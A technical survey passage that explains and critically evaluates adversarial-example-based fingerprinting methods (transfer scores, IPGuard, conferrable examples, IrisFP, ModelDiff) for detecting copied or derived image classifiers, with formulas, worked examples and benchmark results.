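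| The training method as a whole | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Everything (average over the 69 models) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

The first row matters most for a dispute over copying. Two ResNet-50s trained from different random starting weights are independent models, yet about two thirds of the adversarial examples made for one also fool the other. An accuser who took reference models from a mixture of designs would set the threshold a little above 15% and flag an honest competitor who had chosen the same design. This case is plausible because ResNet-50 is one of the most widely used designs.

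A tester who knows the suspect's architecture can address this by using reference models that share it. An unaltered copy should still stand out, with a transfer rate near 100% compared with 69% for the reference models. It's much less clear that a fine-tuned or pruned copy would stand out, and a surrogate with a different architecture might score no higher than an unrelated model. The 69 models in the study include no copies or surrogates, so the study doesn't give a true-positive rate.

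A tester who can only query the suspect can't calculate the whole score either, because making examples by PGD requires the gradients of both models. The tester can run the source model's examples through the suspect, but making examples from the suspect for the other half of the score would require an attack that uses only queries. Such attacks typically take thousands of queries to find a good example.

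### Transfer in one direction only

SAT averages the transfer rates in the two directions, so it gives the same result for 20% transfer each way as for 40% one way and none the other. Unequal transfer is common. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that examples can transfer easily from one model to another but not in the other direction, and that examples made from large models transfer less well than those made from small models.

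The linear calculation shows how this can happen. The angle θ is the same in both directions, but the distances to the two boundaries may differ. Suppose an input lies 3 units from A's boundary and 1 unit from B's, cos θ is 0.5, and the attacker takes steps of 4 units. The step against A moves the input 2 units towards B's boundary, which is enough to cross it. The step against B also moves the input 2 units towards A's boundary, but leaves it 1 unit short.

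*Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) measured transfer between pairs of small networks that had the same starting weights but were trained to have gradients of different sizes. A larger gradient generally means a smaller alteration can change the label. Adversarial examples transferred about equally in both directions when the two networks had gradients of similar size, but not when the sizes were very different. A curve based on gradient size accounted for 93% of the variation in transfer.

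Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) argue in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* that the success rate alone is misleading, because fooling a robust model takes a large alteration, and a large alteration will fool almost any weaker model, whether or not its direction suits that model. They therefore measured how large an alteration must be to fool the second model. On their scale, 1 means that the transferred example needs as small an alteration as an attack with full access to the second model, and 0 means that it needs as large an alteration as an attack that only sends queries.

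Across 48 ImageNet classifiers, adversarial examples made for a randomly chosen model of a different architecture scored −0.16 on average with the best of the three transfer methods. A negative score means they did worse than the query-only attack. Choosing the best source model for each image raised the score to 0.52. Within some families of similar design, scores reached about 0.7. But architecture didn't fully determine transfer. Examples made for one transformer family, ConViT, transferred exceptionally well to another, Twins, despite large differences in design.

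A matching rate can't show which of two related models came first, and these studies give no reason to think that unequal transfer can. The direction in which adversarial examples transfer best depends on the models' robustness, size and gradients, and a derived model can be higher or lower than its source on any of these.

### Transfer compared with internal similarity

If transfer measures relatedness, it should rise with other measures of network similarity. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for this link in 20 convolutional networks. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is computed by running the same images through both networks and comparing which images each layer represents similarly. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and requires access to both models' internal activations.

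The networks were moderately similar, with CKA averaging 0.45 and ranging from 0.32 to 0.57. Transfer varied much more with the attack. PGD examples fooled other networks 46% of the time on average, while several other attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The success rate also varied with the target network, from 68% for the small SqueezeNet to 87% for the largest RegNet. In general, examples made for small networks transferred better, and large networks were easier to fool.

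Klause and Bunzel tried four kinds of correlation and found no consistent relation between CKA and transfer. SqueezeNet and MNASNet were the most similar pair, yet transfer between them was among the lowest.

A decision tree, which predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no splits, seemed to do better. Its predictions were within one percentage point of the true transfer rate 96% of the time for attacks that use only queries and aim at a particular wrong label, and 91% of the time for the corresponding Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest effective alteration. For attacks that use full access to the first model, the share was only about 3% overall. The high figures are weak evidence that similarity predicts transfer, because the tree also received the number of layers in each network, which nearly identifies the network. The same networks appeared in both the training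 and the test pairs, so the tree could have learned how easy each one is to fool without using CKA at all.

The transfer rates are also strange. Attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against the network they were designed for, but 10 of the 14 did better than that on other networks. Large alterations, or images that the second network would have misclassified anyway, might explain this. Rates so close to 100% also leave little variation for similarity to explain. The study gives no support for treating transfer and internal similarity as substitutes for each other, though it doesn't prove that they are unrelated.

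### What changes transfer without changing ancestry

If the weight vectors of two linear classifiers are less than 90 degrees apart, adversarial examples made for one will also fool the other once the perturbation is large enough. A transfer rate therefore means little unless the tester reports the perturbation size and uses the same size on the reference models.

Two methods of making adversarial examples can give very different transfer rates for the same pair of models. In the digit experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, 95% of the examples made with a single gradient step transferred from one neural network to another. When they searched for alterations only within the small region where the first network is exactly linear, 17% transferred. Demontis and colleagues distinguish attacks that stop just across the first model's decision boundary from those that use the whole permitted distance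 to make that model as confident as possible in its mistake. The second kind transfers better, as expected if the second model's boundary lies slightly beyond the first's.

The choice of attack can change which kind of similarity the test detects. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 classifiers to tell real faces from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of training data. They tested all 3,540 ordered pairs with two attacks. AutoAttack is a standard set of methods, and CW-EOT looks for alterations that still work when the image is slightly rotated, shifted or blurred with noise. For each factor, they compared pairs that shared it with pairs that didn't, keeping the other factors fixed.

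| Shared factor | Added transfer, AutoAttack | Added transfer, CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

Under AutoAttack, high transfer is mostly a sign of the same design, while under CW-EOT it is more a sign of the same pretraining or data. An honest competitor might share any of these with the source model. The pretraining effect isn't clear evidence of common ancestry, because in most of the comparisons the two networks shared pretraining data but had different designs, so they couldn't have started from the same weights.

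Hwang and colleagues had found that the choice of attack hardly mattered, with a correlation of 0.98 between scores from PGD and AutoAttack. But they checked this on eight models that differed mainly in architecture and were all trained on ImageNet, so they couldn't tell whether one attack's scores depend more on shared training data. Mamede and colleagues trained only one model for each combination, so the exact sizes of the effects are somewhat uncertain, though the change in order between the two attacks is large.

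Their results also show that the transfer rate depends heavily on who chooses the examples. Average transfer was 7% under AutoAttack and 20% under CW-EOT. When they counted an image as a success if any example from a pool of other detectors worked, the rate rose to 64%, even though the pool excluded detectors with the target's design or its full set of manipulated training images. Anyone who can try many examples and keep the ones that work can make unrelated models look related, and some false ownership claims rely on this.

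Developers often harden a classifier by training it on adversarial examples (adversarial training), which affects transfer in both directions. Tramèr and colleagues found that hardening one of two digit networks widened the average gap between the networks' boundaries, measured in the adversarial direction, from 0.32 to 0.63 units. The first boundary was 1.64 units from the input, so a step of about 2.3 units would typically cross both. They used steps of 5 units, and the resulting adversarial examples still transferred.

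Two hardened models can resemble each other more than two ordinary ones do. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made adversarial examples against small networks from four families and tested them on ordinary and hardened versions of eight larger networks. The hardened targets correctly classified 48% of the examples made against ordinary networks, but only 13% of those made against other hardened networks. The ordinary targets correctly classified 33% and 27%, respectively. Awad and colleagues suggest that hardened models learn to rely on the same meaningful parts of an image, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so disrupting those parts fools all of them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found strong transfer among hardened classifiers with different architectures, and weak transfer outside that group.

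If the source model is hardened, a tester therefore needs hardened reference models, or a competitor's independently built hardened model may look like a copy. A tester could also miss a real copy if someone copied an ordinary model and then hardened it. This would probably reduce transfer from the original, since adversarial examples made on ordinary models work less well on hardened ones, but none of these experiments tried it on an actual copy. PGD often fails against a hardened model, so even an exact copy of one would score below 4.6 on SAT. As with CAPA, it is therefore better to compare a suspect's score with the source's score against itself than with the scale's maximum.

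Fingerprinting methods based on adversarial examples try to avoid these problems by selecting examples that fool known copies of the source model but not the reference models.

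## Fingerprints near the decision boundary: IPGuard and conferrable examples

In *IPGuard*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) searched just past a source model's decision boundary for adversarial examples that fool altered copies of the model but not independent models. Their fingerprints separated every altered copy they made from every independent model they tried, but they tested no surrogates. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum found that IPGuard hardly recognises surrogates, and proposed a way to choose the inputs that takes more computation.

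### How IPGuard makes a fingerprint

IPGuard uses the source model's logits, or raw scores. Let *Z*ₐ(*x*) be the score for label *a* on image *x*. The model predicts the label with the highest score, so its decision boundary is the set of images on which two labels tie for the highest score. The owner makes each fingerprint input as follows.

1. Take a training image and call its label *i*.
2. Choose another label *j* as the target. Random targets also work, but the best results came from the label that the source model considered least likely for that image.
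3. Calculate the objective, which measures how far the image still is from the desired position:

ReLU(*Z*ᵢ(*x*) − *Z*ⱼ(*x*) + *k*) + ReLU(max over *t* ≠ *i*, *j* of *Z*ₜ(*x*) − *Z*ᵢ(*x*))

4. Use the gradient to change the pixels slightly so that the objective falls, and repeat until it reaches 0.
5. Store the final image together with the source model's label for it, which is now *j*.

ReLU(*s*) equals *s* when *s* is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term is zero once the target label's score exceeds the original label's by at least *k*. The second is zero when no third label scores higher than the original one, which keeps the image near the boundary between *i* and *j* and away from the boundary between *j* and a third label.

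Suppose the image shows a daisy, the target is "rose", the only other label is "tulip", and *k* is 2. The source model's initial logits are 5 for daisy, 1 for rose and 2 for tulip, so the objective is 5 − 1 + 2 = 6. After a few steps the logits are 3, 4 and 2. Rose now leads, so the image has crossed the boundary, but the objective is still 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. When the logits reach 2.5, 4.5 and 2, the objective is 0 and the search stops. A gap of 2 between the logits means that the model assigns rose e², or about 7.4, times the probability of daisy.

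Cao and colleagues made 100 inputs for each source model and scored each suspect by its matching rate on them.

IPGuard's search usually takes just a few steps because it doesn't limit how much the image may change. A Carlini–Wagner attack also finds inputs near the boundary, but it is far slower because it looks for the smallest effective alteration. For 100 inputs, it took more than five and a half hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 38 seconds for IPGuard, and 34 hours on ImageNet, compared with about two. IPGuard's alterations were about twice as large on CIFAR-100, where Cao and colleagues measured them, but this hardly matters for a fingerprint because the altered images don't need to pass for ordinary ones.

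### How far past the boundary

The margin *k* gives a fingerprint image some protection against fine-tuning, since even the slightest fine-tuning could change the label of an input exactly on the boundary. Suppose fine-tuning changes each of the source model's logits on the image by at most ε. In the worst case, the target label's logit falls by ε and the runner-up's rises by ε, so the lead shrinks from *k* to *k* − 2ε. The fine-tuned copy still gives the stored label if *k* is greater than 2ε.

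*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to altered copies and a similar one to independent models. An independent model probably labels the original photograph correctly, with its top logit ahead of the second by some margin *m*. Moving the image by a distance *s* changes each logit by at most *L* × *s*, where *L* is the maximum rate at which the model's logits change with the input. The top logit can fall by that much while another rises by the same amount, so the model is guaranteed to keep the original label, and therefore not match the fingerprint, only while 2*Ls* is less than *m*. A larger *k* generally requires a longer move, which may take the image across other models' boundaries too if it is long enough.

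Let δ be the shortest alteration that brings the image to the source model's boundary. Yang and colleagues multiply it by a stretch factor τ and require

1 + 2ε / (*c*‖δ‖) < τ < *m* / (2*L*‖δ‖),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the alteration and *c* is the rate at which the target's lead grows just past the boundary. The left side protects the fingerprint against changes to the copy, and the right side keeps independent models from matching. (The left side is approximate for a real network, because it treats the lead as growing in a straight line.)

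With ‖δ‖ = 1, *c* = 4, *m* = 12 and *L* = 3, τ must lie between 1.5 and 2 if fine-tuning shifts the logits by at most 1, and the owner can choose a point in the middle. If heavier fine-tuning shifts them by up to 2.5, the lower limit rises to 2.25 while the upper limit stays at 2, so no distance satisfies both requirements for this image.

Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated the limits from six derived and six independent models. With cautious estimates, no CIFAR-10 image qualified. When they used the median lead and the median rate of change among the independent models instead of values near the worst case, 56 images qualified and the fingerprint reached an AUC of 0.957. But with those medians, the inequality no longer protects independent models that are more easily fooled than the median. Relaxing the limits much further produced 1,158 inputs but lowered the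 AUC to 0.896. So the theory explains the trade-off well, but it doesn't produce a usable fingerprint with a guaranteed error rate.

Cao and colleagues chose IPGuard's *k* by trying a range of values. As *k* increased, the separation between derived and independent models generally improved and then got worse, though on ImageNet it had not started to get worse by *k* = 200. A lead of 200 logits gives the top class a probability of essentially 1, so an input "near the boundary" in this sense may be one that the source model classifies with complete confidence.

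### What IPGuard recognised

Cao and colleagues used one source model for each of three image collections: CIFAR-10, with ten classes, CIFAR-100, with a hundred, and ImageNet, with a thousand. They made derived suspects from each source by

- fine-tuning the last layer or all the layers
- replacing the last layer's weights with random ones, then training either that layer or the whole network again
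- deleting some of the individual weights, or some of the filters (groups of weights that respond to a visual pattern), then training what remained.

They pruned more and more heavily until accuracy fell by over 3%, and kept only the versions before that point. This gave 15 derived suspects for CIFAR-10, 14 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for ImageNet.

For each of the two CIFAR collections, they also trained 80 independent suspects. Fifty had the same design as the source and differed in their random starting weights. Another 20 were neural networks of two other designs, and ten were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For ImageNet, they used ten public models of various designs, none of which was a ResNet-50 like the source.

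They compared IPGuard with fingerprints made by three standard attacks. The table shows the lowest and highest matching rates on CIFAR-10.

| How the inputs were made | Fine-tuned or retrained copies (4) | Pruned copies (11) | Independent, same design (50) | Independent, other designs (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large gradient step | 87–92% | 74–90% | 6–66% | 2–78% |
| Many small gradient steps | 66–99% | 9–91% | 0–1% | 0–3% |
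| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 70–100% | 0–7% | 0–3% |
| IPGuard | 100% | 71–100% | 0–9% | 0–3% |

The first two rows show the problems with inputs that lie too far past the boundary or too close to it. A single large step tends to carry the image far past the boundary, and one independent model matched on these inputs more often than the most altered copies did. The attack with many small steps stops as soon as the label changes, so its inputs lie just past the boundary. Independent models almost never matched on them, but some of the pruned copies almost never did either.

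With IPGuard's inputs, any threshold between 9% and 71% would have flagged all 15 derived suspects and none of the 80 independent ones. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where the lowest matching rate for a derived suspect was 99% and no independent suspect exceeded 2%, and on ImageNet, where the corresponding figures were 90% and 1%.

AUC can't show how wide such a gap is, because it equals 1 as soon as every derived suspect scores higher than every independent one. Cao and colleagues therefore introduced another measure, the area under the robustness–uniqueness curves (ARUC). Robustness, *R*(τ), is the true-positive rate when the threshold on the matching rate is τ. Uniqueness, *U*(τ), is the share of independent models that the test correctly leaves alone. (The τ here is a threshold and has nothing to do with Yang and colleagues' stretch factor.) The measure averages the lower of the two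 over all thresholds:

ARUC = ∫₀¹ min{*R*(τ), *U*(τ)} dτ

A high value means the owner would make few errors of either kind across a wide range of thresholds. IPGuard scored 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on ImageNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack did about as well, and neither of the other two attacks scored above 0.65.

None of the 50 independent ResNet-20s here matched more than 9% of the fingerprint, whereas Hwang and colleagues found that about two thirds of adversarial examples transferred between ResNet-50s with different random starting weights. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a success. Hwang and colleagues counted any wrong label, while IPGuard counts only one particular wrong label, which the owner chose because it was the least plausible.

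The experiment favours the method in two ways. Cao and colleagues chose the best *k* for each collection using the same suspects they reported results on. An owner without such suspects wouldn't know which *k* to use, although with gaps this large a somewhat worse choice might still work. They also fine-tuned the copies on the source model's own training data, which is unlikely to move the boundaries much. Someone who steals a model will more often want to train it on different data. Later tests have been less favourable. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, IPGuard's AUC was 0.999 for pruned copies but only 0.741 for fine-tuned ones.

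Some of the independent suspects were also too easy to tell from copies. The random forests were right on about 40% of CIFAR-10 images and one of the other two designs on about 65%, compared with 91% for the source model, so no owner would suspect them of being copies. That leaves 60 credible suspects. With 95% confidence, zero false alarms among 60 models rules out only false-positive rates above about 5%. For the ten ImageNet models, the limit is about 26%. The wide gap in matching rates suggests that the true rates are lower for models of these kinds, but the false-alarm counts alone can't establish a rate as low as 1%.

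### Why surrogates escape

An altered copy inherits the source model's boundaries along with its weights, but a surrogate learns only from the source's answers on a collection of photographs. Those answers hardly constrain where the surrogate's boundaries run in the gaps between classes.

IPGuard places its inputs in these gaps. For example, it might alter a photo of a daisy until the source model classifies it as a rose, the label the model had rated least likely. The surrogate's maker would not ordinarily send anything like this image, so the surrogate can disagree with the source model on it even while imitating that model very well on real photographs.

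Cao and colleagues lacked the resources to test IPGuard against model extraction, and they said a thief might evade it through distillation. Lukas and colleagues ran the test and found that surrogates gave the stored label on 17.61% of IPGuard's inputs and independent models on 16.29%, a difference of about one match in a fingerprint of 100 inputs. IPGuard's AUC was 0.63, not much better than guessing.

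The error rates at a fixed threshold look equally poor. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, IPGuard flagged 58% of distilled models and 46% of independent ones. If half of all suspects were distilled from the source, about 44% of the models it flagged would be independent.

### Choosing inputs that surrogates inherit

Unlike an independent model, a surrogate is trained on the source model's mistakes. If the source model mislabels one new photograph in eight, about one eighth of the labels in the surrogate's training set are wrong. Learning these errors should pull the surrogate's decision boundaries somewhat towards the source's. There may therefore be adversarial examples that work on the source model and its surrogates but not on models trained with the true labels. Lukas and colleagues call such examples conferrable, because the source model confers the weakness on models that learn from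 it.

For a set of models *M*, an altered image *x* and a wrong label *t*, let Transfer(*M*, *x*; *t*) be the share of the models in the set that give *x* the label *t*. With *S* for a set of surrogates and *R* for a set of reference models, the conferrability score is

Confer(*S*, *R*, *x*; *t*) = Transfer(*S*, *x*; *t*) × (1 − Transfer(*R*, *x*; *t*)).

Both factors must be close to 1 for the score to be high. Suppose the source model classifies an altered image of a daisy as a rose, and 17 of 18 surrogates and 3 of 18 reference models also classify it as a rose. The first factor is 17/18 = 0.944 and the second is 1 − 3/18 = 0.833, so the score is 0.79.

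An ordinary transferable example that fools all 18 surrogates and 16 of the reference models would score only 0.11. An input that fools 2 of the surrogates and none of the reference models, the sort IPGuard tends to find, would get the same score. Neither is useful to the owner, because the first would implicate almost any model, related or not, and the second would miss most surrogates.

To make the fingerprint, the owner of the source model proceeds as follows.

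1. Train 18 surrogates on the source model's answers and 18 reference models without them.
2. Search for adversarial examples that the surrogates share and the reference models don't. Counting labels gives no gradient to follow, so Lukas and colleagues combine the outputs of the two sets into a single score that changes smoothly, and attack that.
3. Calculate each example's conferrability score and keep only those that reach 0.95.
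4. Send the remaining inputs to the suspect and compare its matching rate with a threshold.

With 18 models in each set, the filter passes only inputs on which every surrogate agrees and no reference model does. A single exception in either set lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944, which is too low to pass.

Lukas and colleagues then tested the fingerprint on ten retrained surrogates and reference models that had not been used to make it. (Retraining here means training a new model on the source's labels, whereas Cao and colleagues used the word for further training of the source's own weights.) Every surrogate matched the fingerprint more often than every reference model did, giving an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard.

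That is a large improvement, but reference models still gave the source model's answer on more than half of the fingerprint, which is surprising after so strict a filter. The most likely explanation is that the search adapted the inputs to the 18 reference models it used, and a new one may behave differently. A matching rate of 60%, which would be overwhelming evidence with IPGuard's inputs, is therefore practically worthless with these. The owner has to set the threshold with fresh reference models, because the ones that helped to choose the inputs would make it far too low. The test included at most ten fresh reference models, so an AUC of 1.0 is compatible with a substantial false-positive rate.

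A separate comparison found a much smaller advantage. *Are You Stealing My Model?* (2022) trained surrogates and independent models of four different designs, five of each, and divided the training images between the owner and the thief. On CIFAR-10, conferrable examples had an AUC of 0.83 for surrogates trained on the source model's labels and 0.90 for those trained on its probabilities. IPGuard's AUC was 0.81 for both. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the figures were 1.00 and 0.97. The share of fingerprint inputs that worked varied widely with the suspect's design. This would explain some overlap, since a surrogate whose design is hard to fool can match less often than an independent model whose design is easy to fool.

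Later methods have kept the idea of choosing inputs with the help of both kinds of model. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, put their inputs near a point where all the decision regions meet, in groups of five slightly different images. They train nine derived and nine independent models and calculate how often each matches each group. Then they rank the groups by

*d* = (μ_derived − μ_independent) / √((σ²_derived + σ²_independent) / 2),

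where μ is the average matching rate and σ its standard deviation. Conferrability uses only the averages. This statistic also penalises a group of images on which models of the same kind behave inconsistently, which should help with the variation between designs. IrisFP's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 across five image collections and several source models, in tests with 120 derived and 120 independent suspects each.

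Surrogates remain the hardest case for some of the newest methods too. Yang and colleagues' own fingerprint had an AUC of 0.979 for fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models but 0.756 for distilled ones. At one threshold, it detected 80% of the distilled models and wrongly flagged 22% of the independent ones. Its AUC for distilled CIFAR-100 models was 0.596.

### Two ways to lose the fingerprint

Lukas and colleagues found that their fingerprint missed two kinds of surrogate. One had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a model to label altered images correctly. This reduces the match because the fingerprint's stored answers are wrong labels for such images.

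*Are You Stealing My Model?* showed that such training can be brief and needs no correct labels. The thief can train a finished surrogate for a few more rounds on altered images, using the labels that the source model gave to the originals. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the AUC to 0.52 for conferrable examples and 0.54 for IPGuard, practically chance. The surrogates lost between 2.5 and 3.8 percentage points of accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet the fingerprints remained somewhat effective, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.65.

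The result can even be worse than chance, because a hardened copy resists the fingerprint inputs and may match the source less often than an ordinary independent model, on which they occasionally work. When Geng and colleagues hardened copies of a handwritten-digit classifier, IPGuard's AUC was 0.067, meaning that an independent model nearly always looked more like the source than a real copy did. Their own method scored 0.929 on hardened CIFAR-10 copies but 0.545 on Tiny-ImageNet, even though the nine derived models it used included hardened ones.

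The other failure came from transfer learning, in which the surrogate's maker takes a model someone else has trained on related images and fits it to the source model's answers. The surrogate's boundaries therefore depend heavily on the earlier model, and the source's answers only adjust them. Developers routinely start from pretrained models because they then need less data, so a surrogate could escape detection without its maker trying to hide anything. The owner could add such surrogates to the 18, but would have to guess which pretrained model a rival might have used.

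### What the owner needs

Both methods require full access to the source model because they use its gradients to search for inputs. An outsider who can only query two companies' services couldn't use either method as described. The suspect model only has to return labels, so a service that hides its probabilities can still be tested. The suspect must use the same set of labels as the source so that their outputs can be compared. Both methods also assume that the accuser is honest and doesn't pick inputs to implicate an independent model.

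IPGuard makes its inputs without any other models, although the owner still needs reference models to set the threshold and some altered copies to choose *k*. Conferrable examples need 36 locally trained models before the search begins. *Are You Stealing My Model?* reports that making the fingerprint for a CIFAR-10 classifier took under eight minutes with IPGuard and about seven hours with conferrable examples. Seven hours is manageable for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, but the owner of a model that took weeks to train would have to train 18 independent models of comparable quality or use weaker ones. Weaker models may agree with the source model less often than a serious competitor's model would.

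## ModelDiff: comparing models that do different tasks

IPGuard and conferrable examples count how often the suspect gives the source model's label, so the two models must have the same set of labels. But developers often change the labels. Suppose a company sells a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 general classes, and a rival turns a copy of it into a classifier for 102 kinds of flower. The rival replaces the last layer, which has one output per label, and briefly trains the new network on photographs of flowers. This is called transfer learning, and it works because the earlier layers, which detect edges and shapes, are useful for both tasks. If the source model labels a fingerprint image "teapot", the flower classifier can't give the same label, even though most of its layers came from the source model.

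In *ModelDiff*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared models that do different tasks by measuring how much the same changes to an image affect each model's output. They also wanted to trace security flaws that a model inherits from the one it was built on.

### Distances instead of labels

The tester prepares pairs of images, each made up of an ordinary photograph *x*ᵢ and an adversarial version of it, *x*′ᵢ, made for the source model. Both models return label probabilities for both images. For each model, the tester then calculates the cosine distance between its two lists of probabilities, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if no label has a nonzero probability in both lists. Both lists come from the same model, so their labels always correspond.

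The distances for all *n* pairs form the model's decision distance vector:

DDV(*f*) = (*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ), where *v*ᵢ = dist(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*′ᵢ))

Its length depends only on the number of pairs, so the tester can compare a model that has 1,000 labels with one that has 102. If *v* is the source's vector and *w* the suspect's, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(*f*, *g*) = Σ *v*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / (√Σ*v*ᵢ² × √Σ*w*ᵢ²)

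Here is an invented example with four pairs.

| Model | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Similarity to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Derived | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.44 |

For the derived model, the products add up to 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.56 + 0.02 = 1.32. The lengths of the two vectors are √1.50 and √1.18, which multiply to 1.33, so the similarity is 1.32 / 1.33, or 0.99. The independent model reacts most to the pairs that hardly affect the source, and its similarity is 0.67 / 1.54, or about 0.44.

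Pairs of ordinary photographs would be much less informative, because any competent animal classifier gives similar outputs for two cats and different outputs for a cat and a dog.

The method requires both models to accept images of the same size, and the suspect to return probabilities. If the suspect returns only its top label, each distance can only be 0 or 1, which loses most of the detail. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes detecting transfer learning from top labels alone as an open problem.

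### Choosing the adversarial images

A useful set of adversarial images *X*′ should move the source model's outputs a long way and move them to different places. Li and colleagues express this as a score to maximise:

divergence = the average of ‖*f*(*x*′ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)‖ over all pairs

diversity = the average of ‖*f*(*x*′ᵢ) − *f*(*x*′ⱼ)‖ over all combinations of two adversarial images

score(*X*′) = divergence + λ × diversity, with λ = 0.5 by default

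Without the second term, the search could push every photograph towards the same wrong label and explore only one part of the boundary. When Li and colleagues stopped considering diversity in both this score and their choice of photographs, the test got a quarter fewer pairs right.

An owner with full access to the source model can raise the score with PGD, the gradient attack used for the transfer score SAT. For a tester who can only query both models, Li and colleagues designed a slower search:

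1. Begin with unaltered copies of the ordinary photographs and calculate the score.
2. Select the images whose outputs have moved less than average, along with those whose outputs are most alike.
3. Pick one position in the image at random. Make one version of the selected images with the value there raised by 0.06 and another with it lowered by 0.06.
4. Query the source model with both versions, and keep the better one if it improves the score.
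5. Repeat, 20,000 times by default.

With this search, the test was right on 70% to 80% of pairs after 20,000 to 60,000 rounds, which took one to three hours. More rounds lowered its accuracy because the images began to fool unrelated models too. The search would also be expensive against a commercial service, since each round tries two versions of possibly dozens of images, and 20,000 rounds could take a million queries or more.

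In *ModelDiff*, starting photographs from unrelated collections worked just as well as those from the source model's own data, but starting from random noise cut the number of correct results by 41%. Using only ordinary images cut it by 39%, and using only adversarial ones by 14%.

Godinot and colleagues found that ModelDiff performed worse with 400 query images than with 100. They suspect that the scores of related and unrelated pairs both rise as the vectors get longer, which narrows the gap between them.

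### Why the threshold needs reference models

In the four-pair example, a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two suspects. With real models, that threshold can fail badly because unrelated vectors usually score well above 0. Distances are never negative, so the products in the formula can't cancel each other out. If two models' distances were unrelated random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, long vectors would have a similarity of about 0.75.

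The cosine also ignores the overall size of the distances. A derived model whose distances are all half the source's still scores 1, which helps the test tolerate some alterations. But if the search succeeds in pushing all the source's distances close to 0.9, any suspect whose distances are roughly equal to one another also scores close to 1, even if they are all 0.05 and the adversarial images hardly affect it.

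*Model Lineage Closeness Analysis* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ModelDiff with a fixed threshold of 0.5. The method flagged all 126 related pairs, but also 51 of 72 unrelated ones, a false-positive rate of 71%. At these rates, if half of all suspect models were derived, only about 59% of its flags would be correct.

Li and colleagues advised against a fixed threshold because the range of scores differs between types of model. They suggested using the highest score that any reference model gets against the source as the threshold instead. If the suspect is an independent model of exactly the same kind as the *n* reference models, the chance that it scores higher than all of them is 1 / (*n* + 1), or 10% with nine reference models and 1% with 99.

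When the disputed models do different tasks, reference models of "the same kind" should do the same task as the suspect model. If the suspect model classifies flowers, good reference models would be flower classifiers built on other companies' pretrained networks.

### The ModelReuse benchmark

Li and colleagues tested ModelDiff on 114 models, a collection they named ModelReuse. They started with two public networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, and adapted each to recognise either 102 kinds of flower or 120 breeds of dog, retraining the last 10% of the layers, the last 50% or all of them. From the 12 resulting transferred models, they made 36 pruned, 12 quantised and 12 distilled models and 12 surrogates with a different architecture. The other 28 models were independent, because they descended from networks trained from scratch on the flowers or dogs.

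The collection contains 144 related pairs. In 84, one model comes directly from the other. In the other 60, a compressed flower or dog classifier is paired with the original ImageNet network from which it was derived in two steps. For each related pair, Li and colleagues made 71 reference pairs by replacing one of the two models with an unrelated one. They counted a result as correct only if the related pair scored higher than all 71.

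ModelDiff was correct on 132 of the 144 pairs, or 91.7%. The table compares it with a method that matches labels on the same images, much as IPGuard does, and with one that compares the networks' internal features, which requires white-box access to both.

| Kind of derivation | Pairs | ModelDiff | Matching labels | Comparing internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a new task | 12 | 100% | not possible | 100% |
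| Pruning 20% or 50% of the weights | 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning 80% of the weights | 12 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Quantising | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation, same architecture | 12 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Surrogate, different architecture | 12 | 0% | 0% | not possible |
| Transfer, then pruning or quantising | 48 | 100% | not possible | 100% |
| Transfer, then distillation | 12 | 100% | not possible | 50% |

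All 12 errors were on surrogates. These had learned only from the source's outputs, while the distilled models had also learned from its internal features, which a thief with only query access couldn't see. The surrogates also had a different architecture, so the benchmark can't show which difference caused the errors. They were less accurate than the other derived models, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that they had acquired less of the source's knowledge. But low accuracy alone doesn't prevent detection, because ModelDiff recognised heavily pruned MobileNets that performed poorly.

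The 91.7% is a true-positive rate. Li and colleagues found no false positives, but only because they set the threshold using the same reference pairs that could have produced them. To measure the false-positive rate, they would have needed more independent models. Many of the replacement models also had a different design from the originals, which makes them easier to tell apart from the originals than a competitor's model might be.

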